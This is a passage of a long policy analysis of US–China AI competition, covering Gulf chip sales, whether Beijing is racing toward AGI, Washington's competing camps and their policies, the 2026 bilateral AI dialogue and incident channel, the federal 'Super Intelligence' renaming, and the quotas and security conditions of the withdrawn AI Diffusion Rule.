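Selling AI chips abroad can raise the American share of the world market while slowing adoption at home. The Commerce Department has authorized large chip purchases by G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, with conditions on security and reporting. If chipmakers can already sell every chip they make, each chip sent to the Gulf leaves one fewer for American cloud companies. Suppose chipmakers can supply 100,000 chips in a year, American cloud companies would buy them all, and 10,000 go to the Gulf. The cloud companies then have a tenth fewer new chips to rent out, so prices rise, and a hospital that could barely justify using AI to read its scans may decide against it.

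Sacks's measure would not reflect this drawback, because an American chip counts the same in Abu Dhabi as in Virginia. The sale would improve his figure if the buyer would otherwise have chosen Huawei. He also wanted the United States itself to have the most computing power, which is harder to achieve alongside large exports while chips are scarce. The exports would also help other countries adopt AI faster. The Emirates already lead Microsoft's ranking, with 70.1 percent of working-age people using AI, more than twice the American share.

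Exporting chips might slow adoption at home only a little. Foreign orders may persuade chipmakers to build more capacity, and a Gulf data center could rent computing power to American companies. In Ding's theory, skills and reorganization also limit adoption more than equipment does. If so, having a tenth fewer new chips would slow an American hospital much less than a shortage of people who know how to fit AI into its work. Exports conflict more with adoption at home for someone who expects AI agents to do that work themselves soon, because every agent needs chips to run on.

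Cheap Chinese models create a conflict in the other direction. Airbnb uses Qwen, a family of models from China's Alibaba, for customer service. This is a loss on Krishnan's measure, but if Qwen does the job well at a low price, it is a gain on Ding's, because an American company is using AI productively. CSIS notes that such cases also distort comparisons of the two countries, because some of America's apparent success at adoption comes from Chinese models. Banning Chinese models would raise American models' share of the home market but make AI more expensive for the businesses that Ding wants to adopt it.

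## Is China trying to reach AGI first?

China's strength in factories and cheap open-weight models may reflect what its government most wants from AI, or only what it can get while advanced chips are scarce. The difference matters greatly to Americans who expect the first country with AGI to gain a decisive advantage. The United States could use some of its lead to make its systems safer without much fear that China would pass it if Beijing isn't trying to get there first, but the same delay could be disastrous if Beijing is trying in secret. The difference matters less to people who expect AI to spread over decades, since a Chinese AGI project would then be one costly research program among many.

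The Chinese government and Chinese companies may also want different things. Alvin Graylin writes in his Asia Society essay that neither government knew much about what DeepSeek was doing until the company became famous in January 2025. A Chinese company could therefore get close to AGI without any national plan to build it.

### What the government has published

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Transformer's critical history of the idea, dates American fear of a race to 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030.

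The fullest statement of Chinese AI policy is now AI Plus, an initiative the State Council announced in August 2025. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030, but it didn't define that rate. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts, China could meet the targets without much change in how people work.

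Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in China's AI Plus initiative, whose most urgent aims are to boost the economy and address demographic problems. But the State Council also called for better basic models and very large computing clusters, which a country would need for frontier training as well as for adoption.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does commit the government to "explore development paths" for general AI, but the phrase is cautious and sets no deadline. The Politburo, a small group of the Communist Party's top leaders, had already called for attention to general AI in April 2023. The Chinese term also translates as "general-purpose artificial intelligence," so an official who uses it may mean one model that is useful in many industries, rather than a machine that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

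China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, put the electricity view most plainly when it compared AI to "the steam engine, electricity and the internet" in the party newspaper People's Daily. The comparison fits Jeffrey Ding's view of AI.

These documents are better evidence of Beijing's aims than speeches to foreigners, because local officials and state companies have to act on them. They suggest that Beijing is probably not openly organizing the country around a race to AGI. They are almost no evidence about whether a secret project exists, because no government would put one in its five-year plan.

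The government's inaction is more informative. Transformer reports no concerted move to centralize computing power, though a serious state-led attempt to build AGI by training ever larger models would require it. China's chips remain spread among competing companies.

### What the companies want

Some of those companies do want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that it was his company's goal. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain to arrive and was only a step toward superintelligence. The head of Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai's GLM models, has expressed the same ambition.

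Chinese AI companies have far less money to pursue AGI than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by spring 2026, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and later said it would spend more. The original promise comes to about $18 billion a year, much of it for ordinary cloud customers, while American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centers. DeepSeek reported using about 2,000 Nvidia chips for the final training of its V3 model in late 2024, not counting earlier experiments.

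Low spending doesn't prove low ambition. Liang said in the same period that the American ban on advanced chips was his problem, and that money never had been. Commercial pressure also pushes these companies toward adoption, whatever their founders want. Graylin says Z.ai gets more than 60 percent of its revenue from installing models on business customers' own machines.

Some prominent Chinese scientists also have a different idea of how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models will get there. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, argue that AGI must be able to act in the physical world. An effort based on their ideas might look like robotics research, and an American analyst who counted only the chips in training clusters could miss it.

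### Choice or shortage?

Specialists on Chinese policy mostly emphasize China's focus on deploying AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Chinese developers are "racing along other axes of progress": efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. Graham Webster of Stanford University says Americans treat AGI as a heroic story in which one laboratory brings humanity into a new era, and that he sees little of this in Chinese discussion. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the Communist Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now.

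Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden administration, thinks China may be covertly committed to reaching AGI before the United States, according to Joseph Webster's *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (2025). Joseph Webster finds little public evidence of such a commitment. But he says Chinese technologists have reason to keep quiet even if they privately expect AGI, because the party sees AGI as a possible source of rival power. If so, the silence that Graham Webster notices is weaker evidence against such a commitment than it seems.

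Claims of a secret Chinese project also deserve suspicion. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One of the officials concluded it was a sales pitch.

Both accounts predict much of the same behavior, which makes them hard to tell apart. A country short of chips would build efficient models, promote adoption and look for profitable uses of AI in its factories whether or not it wanted AGI. Chan himself attributes the Chinese approach partly to constraints on the industry. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, says that betting everything on scale wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital.

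The published plans are weak evidence about whether Beijing is secretly committed to AGI, as an example with invented numbers shows. An analyst starts with a 20 percent belief that it is. If a committed government short of chips would publish adoption plans like these 90 percent of the time, and an uncommitted one 95 percent of the time, reading the plans should lower the analyst's estimate only to 19 percent. If a committed government would have left its chips scattered among rival companies only 40 percent of the time, and an uncommitted one 95 percent of the time, seeing them scattered should then lower the estimate to about 9 percent.

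Sheehan says AI Plus closely matches how the party imagined AI around 2020. The broad American chip controls came in October 2022, so the chip shortage can't have created the emphasis on practical use. But few governments took AGI seriously in 2020, so China's views then are a poor guide to what it would do now with unlimited chips.

China's recent chip purchases are a better test. Washington now licenses sales of Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that Chinese companies may legally buy, but Beijing has made its companies get approval before buying it. On November 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed "a paucity of orders" to China's effort to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that expected AGI to decide the contest within two years would probably want every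 good chip it could get. Beijing's restraint is therefore fairly strong evidence that it does not expect a short takeoff that gives the winner a decisive advantage.

It is much weaker evidence about a longer race. A government that expected AGI in the late 2030s might accept worse chips now so that foreign suppliers couldn't stop it later. Chinese companies also had other ways to get computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented data centers abroad and another 7 percent from smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The United States tightened its rules on rentals in November 2026, so the forecast may no longer hold.

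### What would show that Beijing was racing?

When chips are scarce, a country's aims can show more clearly in what it gives up than in how much it builds. If the government made Alibaba turn away cloud customers so that one laboratory could train a larger model, that would be strong evidence of a race to AGI. So would a transfer of chips from several companies to a single project, or a large, heavily guarded data center with no apparent customers. Joseph Webster speculates that China may be considering a huge AGI campus at a military complex near Beijing.

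Whether Chinese companies keep releasing open weights is another sign of the government's aims. A government that wanted sole possession of AGI couldn't let its companies keep publishing their best models for Americans to download. One company stopping would be weak evidence, since Alibaba is already debating whether open models cost it too much revenue. If DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba all stopped within a few weeks, that would be harder to explain commercially.

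American agencies may have better evidence than any of this, from intercepted messages or human sources. Outsiders can't evaluate that evidence, so officials who cite it without releasing it are asking people to trust them.

Even a correct answer could go out of date quickly. China doesn't need to try to be first if it can follow seven months behind, watch whether AGI gives the United States the power that Aschenbrenner predicts, and then pool its chips. He expects the Communist Party to "wake up to AGI" at some point, and American talk of a race may make that happen sooner. Samm Sacks of New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told her group that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

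### The US–China dialogue

Serious official talks on AI risk began in September 2026. On September 20, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York and kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House four days later. The two governments then announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round by November.

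The White House called the agreed talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using the label that US agencies now apply to AI in general, while the State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported. The American name isn't evidence that Beijing has accepted a contest over superintelligence. The White House didn't define what counts as an incident, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that the talks must not "drift toward global governance."

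On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say in his prepared remarks whether the incident channel was working. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

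Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, saying the two presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved in the decision. This would go further than the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither government put the new understanding in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Bessent described no way to check compliance.

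Xi's words about human control suggest that Beijing takes advanced AI seriously, but they don't show whether it is racing, since a government that was racing would also want its rival to be careful. Detailed talks on model testing could show more. The two governments set the next round for November 27, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On November 24, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the two countries discuss what developers must do before they release a system. To compare such rules seriously, each side would have to tell the other something about its companies' unreleased models.

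## Who in Washington holds which view?

American policy toward China depends on what the people in office expect from AI, and both have changed since 2022. The Biden White House tried to keep advanced chips out of China because it thought AI would become very powerful. In 2025, Trump's AI advisers doubted that AGI was near and wanted the world to buy American technology. The best known of them, David Sacks, has since left the White House, and some people outside government have changed their views, so each view should be listed with the date it was held.

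### Three camps

In August 2025 Joseph Webster of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, sorted people who work on AI and national security into three camps. Sprinters expect AGI soon and think the first country to build it will gain lasting, probably permanent, advantages. Webster puts the technology executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk in this camp, along with Ben Buchanan, Joe Biden's special adviser on AI.

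Marathoners expect AI to improve one industry after another, with no AGI by 2030 and perhaps none ever. They think that running models for users will matter more than training ever stronger ones. Webster calls them the dominant camp among experts in both countries, and his examples include Kyle Chan of Brookings and ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider. Skeptics think AGI is decades away, if it comes at all, and compare the AI boom to the dot-com bubble.

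Each camp would spend money differently. A sprinter would build huge data centers as fast as possible, hoard chips and try to hold back China's AGI research. Webster thinks a consistent sprinter would even consider scrapping the next generation of fighters and attack submarines to pay for this. If AGI did not arrive, the United States would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars while China secured its industrial lead. A marathoner would build smaller data centers near customers, improve the electricity grid and look to India for engineers. A skeptic would rather buy ships and long-range weapons, and might let China waste its money on AI.

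Webster's camps are a useful start, but some people fit them badly. He counts Narayanan and Kapoor as skeptics, although their comparison of AI with electricity is close to the marathoners' view. He also has no camp for officials whose main goal is a large share of the world market, such as Sacks and Sriram Krishnan in 2025.

### Where individuals stand

| Who, and when | Expected takeoff | Gap that counts most | Preferred policy |
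| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buchanan and the Biden team, 2022–2025 | Fast, in the view of some officials | Frontier | Keep advanced chips from China |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Short | Frontier | Build data centers quickly, protect secrets, get there first |
| Amodei, 2024 and September 2026 | Soon; by 2026, already starting | Frontier | Restrict rivals' chips; in 2026, slow the frontier |
| Sacks and Krishnan, 2025 | No runaway leader, AGI not imminent | World market share | Export American AI |
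| Ding, 2023–2025 | Decades of gradual spread | Adoption | Train many people to apply AI |
| Kahl and Mitre, 2025 | Uncertain | Several at once | Chip controls, AI in industry, finance for poorer countries |

The Biden team's reasons for its broad chip controls are harder to establish than its actions. It issued the controls in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Transformer cites WIRED reporting that traced them to a few officials, including Buchanan and Jason Matheny, who had studied threats to human survival at Oxford. In Transformer's view, worry about AGI was part of the motive from the start. It says that after ChatGPT's release, some officials came to expect AGI to arrive soon and suddenly and give whoever built it lasting dominance.

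Buchanan himself gave a plainer account in KJZZ's *Ex-White House AI adviser weighs in on national security* (November 23, 2026). He said the team took office convinced that AI would get very powerful, that it would matter for national security and that chips were driving the increase. Someone could hold all three beliefs without expecting AGI or a fast takeoff. If a chip can train a system that finds targets better, a government may want to keep that chip from a rival's army even if AI never does most intellectual work.

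Others explicitly called for a race to AGI. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues note.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that an alliance of countries develop AI quickly while keeping key chips from its rivals. He called this an "entente strategy" and credited it to a draft from the research organization RAND. As Transformer describes the plan, authoritarian countries could then become liberal democracies and share the economic benefits, or face a stronger military equipped with AI. China would have to concede more than under Aschenbrenner's plan, which would offer it noninterference once America had won.

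In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate on the speed of progress, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators without waiting for its competitors.

The two positions can fit together, although the change looks like a reversal. Chip controls could allow more time for caution, because a country whose rival is short of chips can slow down with less risk of being overtaken. International cooperation is harder to reconcile with the entente, because China has little reason to agree to a common pace with governments that are trying to keep it behind.

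Krishnan rejected the premise of both plans, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong," according to Transformer. AI has since begun to lead a substantial share of Anthropic's research, which is still far short of AGI but makes "proven wrong" look premature.

Sacks's position has been less steady than his reputation suggests. In June 2026, after leaving the White House, he measured the American lead in time rather than market share. He warned that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and could lose that lead through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

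If no model can pull far ahead of the others, as Sacks argued in August 2025, losing a lead of a few months should not be a disaster. He could answer that customers choose the best models, so even a small lead helps American companies sell more. This is plausible for the most demanding customers, but it fits less well with the success of cheap Chinese models, which people choose even though better ones exist.

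### Kahl and Mitre's five races

Colin Kahl, the former Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of RAND think the usual picture of a single race is too simple. In Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, a 2025 summary of their *Foreign Affairs* article, they describe five:

- **Innovation.** American companies are narrowly ahead on the way to AGI. The government should make sure they have power, data and talent, enforce strict export controls and improve security at their laboratories.
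- **National security.** The Pentagon buys slowly and doesn't get early access to the latest models, while China's state can push commercial technology into its military. Kahl and Mitre want companies and agencies to develop tools together, for example in cybersecurity and biodefense.
- **The economy.** China is ahead in physical industries. The authors propose tax credits and grants for AI in factories, logistics and energy, with retraining for workers who lose their jobs.
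- **The world's AI infrastructure.** American investors concentrate on rich countries, which leaves much of Africa, Asia and Latin America to Chinese suppliers with "good enough" systems. Washington should help finance alternatives.
- **The race to the bottom.** Competition tempts both sides to neglect safety, so they should cooperate narrowly, starting with information about AI incidents.

Kahl and Mitre describe five races between the US and China, and say the American position is much weaker in the other four than in innovation. Their second race includes military use, which the frontier, adoption, manufacturing and market-share gaps leave out. They think both countries should refuse to run the fifth. The Trump administration, which shares few of their assumptions, agreed on an incident channel with China in September 2026.

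The list gives little help when the races conflict. Strict export controls protect the lead in innovation, but depending on how Washington writes them, they can also push foreign governments toward Huawei. Kahl and Mitre lean toward the view that victory will depend on who uses AI best, because the first country to reach the frontier may not gain a decisive advantage. If so, Washington should be willing to give up some of its lead in models to use AI better in its economy and armed forces, but Kahl and Mitre don't say how much.

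### The same belief, different policies

Expectations about AI are a poor guide to the policies people will support. Rendall and colleagues accept that AGI may come soon, that superintelligence could follow quickly and that it might give one state a decisive advantage. They still want the United States to avoid a race and to improve safety, alone if necessary. They fear losing control of AI more than coming second, and they don't think China is racing yet.

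Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, also take superintelligence seriously. They think an American lead is worth having, much like a lead in any other competitive industry, and would pursue it through energy, chip design and data centers. But they call it extraordinarily reckless to deploy a superintelligent system before anyone knows how to make it follow human goals. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 and proposed a ban on superintelligence, which suggests they consider it possible (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

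People in more than one camp support chip controls. Kahl and Mitre favor them but doubt that the first country to AGI will win everything. In autumn 2026, a spy scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, which also involved allegations of chip smuggling, gave members of both parties another reason to support controls, whether or not they had an opinion about takeoff. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting push for stricter controls in the annual defense bill.

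Sprinters don't have to support the tightest possible controls. Webster points out that a sprinter who worried about an AI bubble might loosen controls on chip sales to the Middle East so that foreign partners would share the cost of data centers. The sprinter would have to accept a greater risk that Chinese companies could use the chips.

Some of those who deny that AGI is near also talk about dominance. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 makes "global dominance" its goal, on the grounds that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the standards and get the economic and military benefits. This argument about market share can justify an urgent contest with China even if AI never improves itself and no country ever gets a decisive strategic advantage.

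People in Washington use the same words for very different goals. Arbel and Tokson argue that a lasting military victory would require the United States to conquer China, destroy its ability to do AI research or frighten it into permanent submission. Aschenbrenner discusses something like this openly, but an official who wants Brazil to buy American cloud services needs none of this. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that "speed wins" in military AI, but he did not make clear what the United States would win.

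### Does interest explain belief?

In *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues argue that technology companies have used the race with China to get what they already wanted from Washington. A Transformer article by one of the co-authors gives much of the evidence. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its comments on the AI Action Plan, and used it to justify proposals ranging from new data centers to looser copyright rules. Scale AI, which warned Congress that China was outspending the United States on AI, won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.

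Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer that in Washington people can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." That is a good reason to be suspicious when a company says the race requires a policy it would profit from.

The companies' interests differ, however. Nvidia profits from selling chips and calls export controls "misguided." Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who need those chips, and it wants tighter controls. Many officials have business ties too. Transformer lists David Sacks as an investor in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. It also reports that Krishnan came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, came from Scale AI.

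Donors have also shaped the debate. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded RAND, the Georgetown center CSET and fellowships that placed AI specialists in government under Biden. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

Sacks, one of the critique's targets, has made a similar accusation against the other side. After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026, Sacks said on the *All-In* podcast that "safetyist" groups were "deeply aligned with Anthropic," which he said had funded them for years and was about to go public. He claimed their real aim was to give the government control of all models and chips, according to Freedom Bunker's *Was Jensen Taken Out Over Open Source?* (2026). Nvidia's board reinstated Huang less than two weeks later.

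An argument isn't wrong just because the people making it would profit from it. Nvidia, which profits from sales to China, says that export controls push China to build its own chips, and anyone can test this against what Chinese chipmakers produce. Webster makes the same point about sprinters. He acknowledges that technology executives would profit from a race, but says that some national security specialists reached similar conclusions from technical evidence, and that AI has repeatedly progressed faster than experts forecast.

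A speaker's interests matter more when a claim rests on knowledge that outsiders lack. If a company would say its unreleased model is close to AGI to raise money, whether or not that was true, its statement is almost no evidence. Policymakers can reduce this problem by relying on independent tests and giving more weight to statements that hurt the speaker's own interests. Amodei's call to slow the frontier may not be such a statement, because although Anthropic sells frontier models, a slowdown that also bound its competitors could protect its position.

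Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 and soon afterwards launched a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centers. Transformer put the fund's size at more than $1.5 billion in spring 2026. It is hard to tell from this sequence whether he wrote the essays to attract investors or invested based on a forecast he believed. Either way, he would now lose a great deal if investors decided that the AI boom had been a mistake, which is relevant to readers of his later forecasts.

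### From "AI" to "SI"

Since autumn 2026, it has been harder to infer officials' beliefs from the words they use. On September 22 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States should say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports that Kratsios used the new term at the Security Council the next day. On September 29 Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents.

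Trump said he changed the name because the old one undersold the technology. The timing suggests a political reason as well. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* describes the change as an attempt to improve AI's image, and cites a poll in which 71 percent of respondents preferred stricter limits on AI and 73 percent said they would oppose a new data center in their community.

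The order gives "super intelligence" (SI) the same meaning that AI already has in federal law, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. That includes ordinary spam filters. Agencies don't have to rewrite old regulations or contracts. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* concludes that the order changed federal terminology but not which technologies the law covers. Trump gave Kratsios sixty days to propose a new legal definition, which could have real effects if Congress adopted it.

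Some agencies mainly renamed existing programs. The Commerce Department's gateway for AI exports is now the National SI Center, but in early October the file name of the image at the top of its page, International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026), still included "National AI Center." The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that it took over the work of an Artificial Intelligence Task Force announced in January and added duties such as coordinating prosecutions and protecting American technology from foreign states.

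The largest new body, the Super Intelligence Force, takes only its name from the new vocabulary. Trump promised an "AI force" on September 19, three days before his UN speech, according to *Trump says he will appoint a new AI adviser, without providing details* (2026).

In late November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. That could affect what companies tell investors, but neither the commission nor the White House gave details. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule would probably need a formal rulemaking process and could face a free-speech challenge.

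The change makes quotations from officials easy to misread. An official who said in 2024 that America must win the race to superintelligence probably held a sprinter's view, but one who says in December 2026 that America must lead in super intelligence may only be following the order. Even Sacks's remark on November 7 that "we're talking about superintelligence here" is ambiguous, because he was warning about government surveillance, which does not require AI as powerful as Bostrom's superintelligence.

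### Who holds office

Sacks stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). He still has a formal channel to the president as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

On October 4, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The Russian newspaper Vedomosti, citing Axios, reported on November 23 that Clayton would also run the White House cyber office until the Senate confirmed a permanent head.

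Trump's instructions to the Force don't make clear which view it will take. He asked it to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America ahead, which could refer to models, exports or military use. It also has 120 days, until around the beginning of February 2027, to assess AI's risks and recommend how far the federal government should oversee the technology. An intelligence chief is likely to pay more attention than an investor would to spies, smuggling and misuse, but we can't infer from that whether he expects a short takeoff.

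Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January, when they will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. The new majority has promised to investigate AI companies and chip sales, but it may still accept the idea of a race with China. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on December 1, has warned that if America falls behind China on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere."

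## What did the AI Diffusion Rule assume, and why was it withdrawn?

In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, BIS issued an export rule based on one set of expectations about AI. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI Diffusion Rule) required a license to send the most advanced AI chips to any country, with broad exceptions for allies. Earlier controls had covered China, other countries under a US arms embargo and, since 2023, parts of the Middle East and Central Asia. Exporters had to comply with the new rule from May 15. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it. The rule never stopped a shipment, but BIS had used it to specify, with unusual precision, how far behind the frontier Washington wanted most of the world to stay.

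### Three groups of countries

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the rule in an archive of AI laws, lists 18 favored allies: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten of the 27 European Union members. Companies from these countries could buy unlimited chips for use there if they certified that they wouldn't pass them on to outsiders or rent them out for training frontier models.

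The strictest limits applied to places under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) counts 25. BIS would normally refuse applications to send chips to these places or to companies headquartered in them, wherever the companies' data centers were, so a Chinese company couldn't avoid the restriction by building in Brazil.

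The middle group included every other country, from Israel, India and Poland to Yemen. BIS would normally approve chip sales to a middle-group country up to a quota for 2025 through 2027, and would refuse sales beyond it.

### From TPP to chips

BIS set the quotas in total processing performance (TPP) because a count of chips would treat old and new chips as equal. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training AI in 2024, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. It does twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

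Each middle-group country had a quota of 790 million TPP (total processing performance), equal to 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* estimates that these chips would cost about $1.25 billion. A government that gave Washington security assurances could get up to twice as many.

The quota of 50,000 H100s equals only about 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips in processing power. CSIS warns that the quota would therefore shrink over time, but only the number of chips would have fallen, while the processing power stayed the same. The country would have fallen behind the United States because builders there kept adding chips without any limit.

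The quota was large enough to train a powerful model. BIS set the threshold for frontier models at 10^26 training operations, about ten times as many as GPT-4 needed. If a country put its whole quota into one cluster running at 40 percent of peak speed, the cluster would do about 2 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 in about two months. India could therefore have trained a model that counted as frontier by the January 2025 standard, but its quota was too small to match the much larger training runs that BIS expected by 2027.

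The quota did not apply to small buyers. Any company outside the embargoed countries could import 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) points out that a buyer could set up several shell companies and claim the allowance for each. Ten companies using the full allowance for three years would have imported as much computing power as a country's entire quota. Carnegie proposed cutting the allowance to about 300 H100s and doubling it each year for three years.

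### Approved data center operators

Companies that wanted to build large data centers in the middle group could apply for a special status that exempted them from the country quotas. Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could get a single approval valid almost everywhere. They could put up to 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the favored countries, but no more than 7 percent in any single middle-group country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

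An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s, for example, could put 250,000 in the middle group of countries, including 70,000 in Malaysia, which is more than Malaysia's own quota. The country quotas therefore limited local companies much more than they limited the largest American cloud providers.

A company based in a middle-group country needed separate approval for each country where it wanted to install chips. In each, it could have up to about 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025, 270,000 by the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. According to The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), BIS set these limits "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind" the cluster it thought the most advanced models would need. So BIS expected those models to need 270,000 H100s at the end of 2025, the number it would allow these companies a year later. That is 2.7 times the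 limit for the end of 2025, which gives a rough idea of the computing advantage BIS expected from a year's delay.

To get approval, operators had to keep windows out of server areas, post roving guards or install perimeter sensors with a fifteen-minute response time, and report their chips to BIS twice a year. They had to remove certain Chinese equipment and refuse access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese military or intelligence services. They also could not train frontier models outside the favored countries, or rent out chips for that purpose to companies from elsewhere.

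They could, however, run finished models for customers in the middle group. BIS put the tightest limits on training, so a Kenyan hospital could have used the best American model over the internet. The rule therefore restricted adoption abroad less than one might expect from its quotas, although a country with few chips of its own would have depended on foreign companies for the service.

### Controlling a file

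The rule also contained the first American export controls on model weights. They applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training took more than 10^26 operations. BIS would presumptively deny exports of these weights to companies from outside the favored countries. The controls also covered weights that foreign developers produced on American-controlled chips.

The rule's control on model weights exempted open-weight models, along with any closed model that took less computing power to train than a model as capable as the best open one would (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) explains this in slightly simpler terms). The threshold would rise whenever anybody published a stronger open model. That was sensible, because there is little point in restricting a model when a rival can download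 one just as good, but it also meant that Chinese developers could narrow the control by publishing stronger models themselves. If the best open models trail the American frontier by about seven months, as Chinese models have on average, the control would cover only the closed models of roughly the last seven months.

### Which steps need a short takeoff?

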